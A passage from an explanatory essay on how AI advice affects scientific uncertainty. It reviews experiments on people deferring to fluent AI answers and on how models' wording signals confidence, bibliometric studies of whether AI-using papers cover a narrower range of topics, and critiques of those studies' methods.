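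It was also fairly reasonable for participants to believe the AI. They couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong, and many had probably used better models. When the researchers gave the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone who copied a model that got five of the six right would score 83%, about three times what people managed alone. That person would be better off overall for giving up "I don't know", but would have no warning that the sixth answer was wrong.

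The experiments therefore show that wrong but fluent advice can lead people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. They do not measure how often this happens in science, because the advice was wrong by design and the participants were members of the public with a few cents at stake. Scientists have reputations to protect and can check an answer against the literature. The team also has not tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

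"I don't know" is also a crude measure of uncertainty. The researchers counted "green?" as an answer, although the question mark shows some doubt. In a scientific dispute, the best response is often to name the rival explanations, but a question about the colour of a turtle does not call for that.

### When people resist advice

Other experiments have found people too reluctant to take advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. The participants used the advice less than they could have. Similarly, people in earlier research on advice typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's.

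How much people already know, or think they know, may explain part of the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. This was an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, but it fits the film experiments, where most people had little information to base an answer on.

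If the same pattern holds for researchers, specialists would defer less to AI advice within their own subject than when they read outside it or face a question so new that nobody has formed a firm view.

### What users infer from the wording

People can discount a doubtful answer only if something in it signals the doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well a model's answers signal doubt to readers. In the study, 301 American adults each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

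GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For all three, the model's confidence was much better calibrated than participants' estimates of its accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the models' information about their own reliability was therefore not reaching users.

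The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models look less reliable here than they would in ordinary use. They answered only 50 to 63% of the questions correctly. People used to better performance would have overestimated the models in this test even if their expectations were sensible elsewhere. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

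In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had them begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave the lowest estimates for "not sure" and the highest for "sure". A summary that turns "may" into "is" therefore removes information that readers would have used.

Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) also made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than seeing only the answer and how sure the model was. But people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A detailed account of one mechanism could therefore seem better supported than a brief one based on the same evidence.

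Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as low-confidence answers that began with "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed substantially, but neither closed completely. This result is a simulation based on existing responses, because no new participants used a system that worked this way.

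Better wording did not make people's own answers more accurate either. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to choose a better one. They also could not decline to answer or look for more evidence, as a scientist would need to do after such a warning.

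### Few experiments on researchers

Very few experiments appear to have tested whether AI advice changes researchers' confidence in a hypothesis or makes them drop competing ones. Bao and colleagues asked thousands of scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses, but not whether reading them had changed the scientists' confidence in their own hypotheses. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research design with and without AI, but its before-and-after questions on confidence concern the use of AI in research, not the hypotheses.

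The closest evidence comes from scientists who wrote a climate assessment with an AI assistant for *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026). In a survey afterwards, 31% agreed that the AI's first draft had anchored their thinking, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. None fully trusted the AI, and they wrote most of the final report themselves. These results suggest more caution than the film experiments do. However, the percentages suggest that only about 13 people responded, and people may not notice when their thinking has been anchored.

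Records of what scientists type depend less on memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. OpenAI, which carried out the research, reports that 68% of the scientists used it to develop research ideas. They often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when working on a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

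The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. They may have accepted the other answers without question, checked them elsewhere or ignored them. The messages show that scientists get AI advice while choosing what to study.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether AI answers erode scientific uncertainty. Researchers could ask specialists to divide 100 points among the explanations for an open problem in their field, show them either one confident AI answer, a list of rival explanations with the evidence for each, or nothing, and then ask them to divide the points again. If a typical specialist moved from 60/30/10 to 90/9/1 after reading one AI answer with no new evidence, that would be the kind of erosion that matters for science.

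### A growing backlog of hypotheses

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that, in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This suggests that AI is not persuading scientists that their questions are settled, since one might then expect them to have fewer hypotheses left to test.

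The most likely reason is that AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, describes a hypothetical research group that has 10 promising ideas a month before AI and can test 8 of them. With AI, it has 100 ideas and can test 10, so 90 go untested even though the group is testing more than before.

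The scientists also seem to check AI output before accepting it. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

These answers suggest that open questions are not simply vanishing, but the range of hypotheses could still be narrowing. The size of a backlog doesn't show how different its hypotheses are. A laboratory in 1955 could have had thirty new ideas about how acid causes ulcers and no plan to look for bacteria. If a backlog shrinks, scientists may have tested the hypotheses or lost interest in them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

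Another weakness of self-reports is that scientists can't count the ideas that never occurred to them, so someone under the illusion of having explored every option would answer the survey honestly but incorrectly. The survey also has no comparison group of similar scientists without AI, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that AI may narrow what scientists study. Nearly half of the scientists said it encouraged them to choose safer projects, with plenty of data and clear ways to judge success, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. Yet more than 60% said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. A scientist can therefore have more hypotheses but choose from a smaller range of questions.

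## Forty-one million papers: has AI use narrowed research?

Scientists give conflicting accounts of whether AI has narrowed their own work, so several teams have examined published papers instead. One of the largest studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. Papers that used AI covered a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers, although scientists who used AI published more and received far more citations.

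The most common AI methods in this study include support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. Most of the AI use did not involve chatbots; language models were widely available for only about two of the 45 years studied.

### Finding the AI papers

Hao and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its first examples came from eight specialist AI journals and conferences. The program classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI papers.

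To check the program, three experts read each of 1,320 papers, and they nearly always agreed. The program scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of marked papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers it found. AI papers are so scarce that even rare mistakes matter. If the program wrongly marked one ordinary paper in a thousand, about 41,000 of the 311,000 papers it marked would be errors. But adding ordinary papers to the AI group would probably make the group look more varied, so such errors are unlikely to explain the narrowing.

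The larger problem in studying scientific uncertainty is that the program can't detect some uses of AI. If a biologist asks a chatbot for a hypothesis and tests it with ordinary methods, the program would classify the biologist as working without AI.

### Measuring breadth and engagement

To measure breadth, the researchers used embeddings of the titles and abstracts to give each paper a position in a space with 768 dimensions. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, found the average position of each sample, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

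knowledge extent = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. For example, five papers at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line have an average of 5 and an extent of 5. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure refers to a distance, so it does not mean that 4.63% of research topics disappeared. The extent also depends on a single outlying paper. If the papers at 4 and 6 both moved to 5, the extent would still be 5, even though the papers would be more alike. But a second measure, which reflects how evenly all the papers are spread, was also lower for AI papers.

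Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another:

engagement = 2k / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of papers that cite the original and k is the number of citations among them. Ten papers could have at most 45 citations among them, so nine citations give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which would reduce the nine citations in this example to about seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers cite the same popular paper without building on each other's work.

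Low engagement could also mean that a tool is useful in many fields. A program that counts cells in images might attract citations from cancer researchers and botanists, who have little reason to cite each other. The study partly supports this reading, because the papers that cited an AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider than those that cited a non-AI paper. But the closest pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much more alike than the closest pairs that did, so some groups may have unknowingly duplicated work.

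### Why AI users publish more

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

Productive scientists may be more likely to count as AI users simply because they publish more. In the career analysis, the researchers classified scientists by whether they had published any AI papers. If AI had no effect on output and every paper had a 1% chance of using it, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of being classified as an AI user, compared with 10% for a scientist with ten papers.

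Comparing similar scientists gives much smaller differences. In the supplement to the preprint, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who first used AI in their third year with others who had a similar early record but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing about 10% more papers and receiving 24% more citations a year. The two groups could still have differed in ambition, funding or choice of subject, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

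### Narrower papers or a narrower science?

The main comparison is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. AI papers could be narrower without making science as a whole narrower. If a tenth chemist joins a department and chooses a popular topic, the other nine can keep working on their own topics. Science narrows only if AI work replaces more varied work, and the study does not directly measure whether it does.

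Shared vocabulary could also explain part of the gap. Abstracts about detecting tumours and classifying rocks will use some of the same terms if both studies use neural networks, so the embedding may place them closer together than their subjects warrant. Papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy, might look narrow for the same reason. Comparing AI papers with those papers would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

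Hao and colleagues suggest that researchers use AI more on topics with plentiful data. Topics whose papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset" had more AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 after 2022. A topic's funding and earlier citations were almost unrelated to its use of AI. But AI papers were still narrower when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the narrowing. The researchers worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

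Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar result by a different method. They had a language model read abstracts from 227 million works, extract the sentences about methods and decide whether those methods were AI. Research that used AI was again concentrated in fewer topics, and it relied more on established statistical methods. Because the two studies agree, a fault in one classifier is unlikely to explain the result. However, both studies used the OpenAlex database and compared AI work with other work.

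Even if research has lost topics, it may not have lost answers. Cuprate superconductivity is a single narrow topic, yet physicists have defended several rival mechanisms for it. If more physicists moved into that topic, the range of topics would shrink, but the range of explanations might grow. Embeddings are also poor at detecting a loss of answers, because papers that defend opposite explanations of the same measurements use many of the same words.

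The study also found almost no relationship between a subfield's breadth and either its citations or how far its papers displaced earlier work. Both are crude measures of scientific success, but they provide no evidence that a slightly narrower field does worse.

### Research topics after ChatGPT

Nobody appears to have published a full re-analysis of the *Nature* study, but others have tested whether research narrowed when language models arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differed, from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

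Topic diversity stayed nearly flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022 and may have slowed slightly since 2021. Most of the apparent sharp fall in the health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and authors' roles, which more journals had begun to include. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, the trends became much steadier.

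Formatting cannot explain every report of narrowing. The medical papers that Bao and colleagues analysed also became less spread out in topic after 2022, and that analysis used only titles and abstracts, which normally leave out licences and authors' roles. The two teams' disagreement about medicine is therefore unresolved. Flaws in data have distorted other large studies of this type. VUB (2026), a university in Brussels, describes its researchers' critique, which shows that dataset errors could partly explain a widely reported decline in disruptive research.

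*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that research had broadened. The average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share who entered a new field rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

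Individual scientists can each study more topics without science as a whole covering more. If one scientist studies A and another studies B, and both then study A and B, each covers twice as many topics, though together they cover no new ones. But Zheng and colleagues also found that papers in major fields became more evenly spread across about 3,000 topics, which suggests a collective change.

Language models may not have caused the gap, because scientists whose later papers showed strong signs of AI writing had already worked in more fields than others before 2023. The gap then widened, so AI may have helped people who were already inclined to explore, but the study cannot separate this effect from other changes in their work.

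### Two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked more directly at language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physical and computing sciences), bioRxiv (mainly biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted each author as a language model user from the first of that author's papers that their detector flagged.

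After that point, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors with no flagged papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the study's method of dating adoption can create such a rise even if AI has no effect.

Suppose an author submits μ papers a month on average, at random times, and a detector flags each paper with probability p whether or not AI helped to write it. The month before the first flagged paper cannot contain any flagged papers, so it tends to be a quiet one, with an average output of μ(1 − p). Later months have no such restriction and average μ. The apparent increase is therefore:

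output after / output before = μ / [μ(1 − p)] = 1/(1 − p)

If p is 0.3, output seems to rise by 43%. Renault and colleagues also reproduced the arXiv analysis, then replaced the detector with rules unrelated to AI. The table converts their average estimates into percentages.

| How they flagged papers | Apparent rise in output (%) |
|---|---|
| Signs of AI writing | 43 |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45 |
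| At random | 35 |
| Signs of AI writing, in a period before ChatGPT | 12 |

Language models may still help people publish more, but a rise measured this way is weak evidence that they do. The critique does not cover Kusumegi and colleagues' other findings, two of which are relevant to the range of ideas.

Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if polished writing no longer helps editors to recognise careful work, they may rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would make it harder for an unknown researcher with an unusual idea to get a hearing.

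The other finding is evidence against narrowing. Authors who adopted language models became about 12% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. Readers' choices changed in a similar way after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. People who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers.

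These results count against the fear that language models send everyone to the same famous papers, but they do not show that researchers as a group cite a wider range of ideas. If a thousand authors began to cite the same obscure new paper, their references would become newer and less famous but also more alike. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) reports that papers with more AI writing drew on relatively narrow sources but were also more disruptive, meaning that later authors tended to cite them without also citing the earlier work they built on.

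### Could AI help science escape lock-in?

Human science may already be too narrow. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to someone who always walks downhill and stops in the nearest valley, although a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. Researchers improve the theories they know, universities teach those theories, and funders reward results that fit them. Reaching a better theory may take years of work that produces worse results at first.

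In one of Mabrok's examples, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1894 that circulating air explains how wings produce lift. The Cambridge establishment dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester was an outsider. German researchers developed a similar theory that gave useful predictions, and British scientists eventually accepted it. The history of ulcer treatment is similar, since each improvement in antacids and surgery gave physicians another reason to keep focusing on stomach acid.

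Mabrok proposes using AI to explore theories that people have neglected. AI learns from the same literature that created the lock-in, however. Mabrok thinks this problem can be overcome but also warns that AI could strengthen lock-in. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a related case for AI systems that generate many candidate models, test them against data and propose experiments to choose between them. It argues that human intuition has left most possible hypotheses unexplored.

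Some published evidence supports the optimists. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared AI papers with others in a sample of more than a million. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways but were less associated with new concepts. Such papers can also be narrow as a group. If a hundred botanists each apply the same neural network to leaves, each paper may combine botany and computing in an unusual way while all hundred closely resemble one another.

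The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between what scientists already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them. More novel work becomes worthwhile only when AI is sufficiently capable. If Gans is right, a narrowing measured with the machine learning of the 2010s may not be a good predictor of how the AI of 2026 affects research.

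### Incentives or tools?

Scientists have reasons to choose safe topics even without AI. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that language models mostly worsen an existing conflict between what advances a career and what advances knowledge. Survey experiments, for example, spread through political science because they offer a reliable route to publication, and Farrell thinks many of them add little. Language models reproduce such standard formats well, so they could lead to many more of these papers. Farrell also stresses that the *Nature* study reports associations and was not designed to detect the use of language models.

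Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* similarly objects to treating AI as a way to speed up science without asking what slows it down. The research group of James Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, partly agrees. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, the group says local incentives push scientists to refine what they already know. It wants AI that seeks out surprises and helps researchers collect new kinds of observation, instead of only analysing existing data.

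AI can still affect these incentives. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, which gives scientists a reason to choose questions that AI can handle. But any fashionable method might have the same effect. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, another field that grew quickly, and found that nanotechnology's citation advantage eventually disappeared while AI's persisted. They did not compare the breadth of research in the two fields, a comparison that would help show whether AI narrows research more than earlier fashions did.
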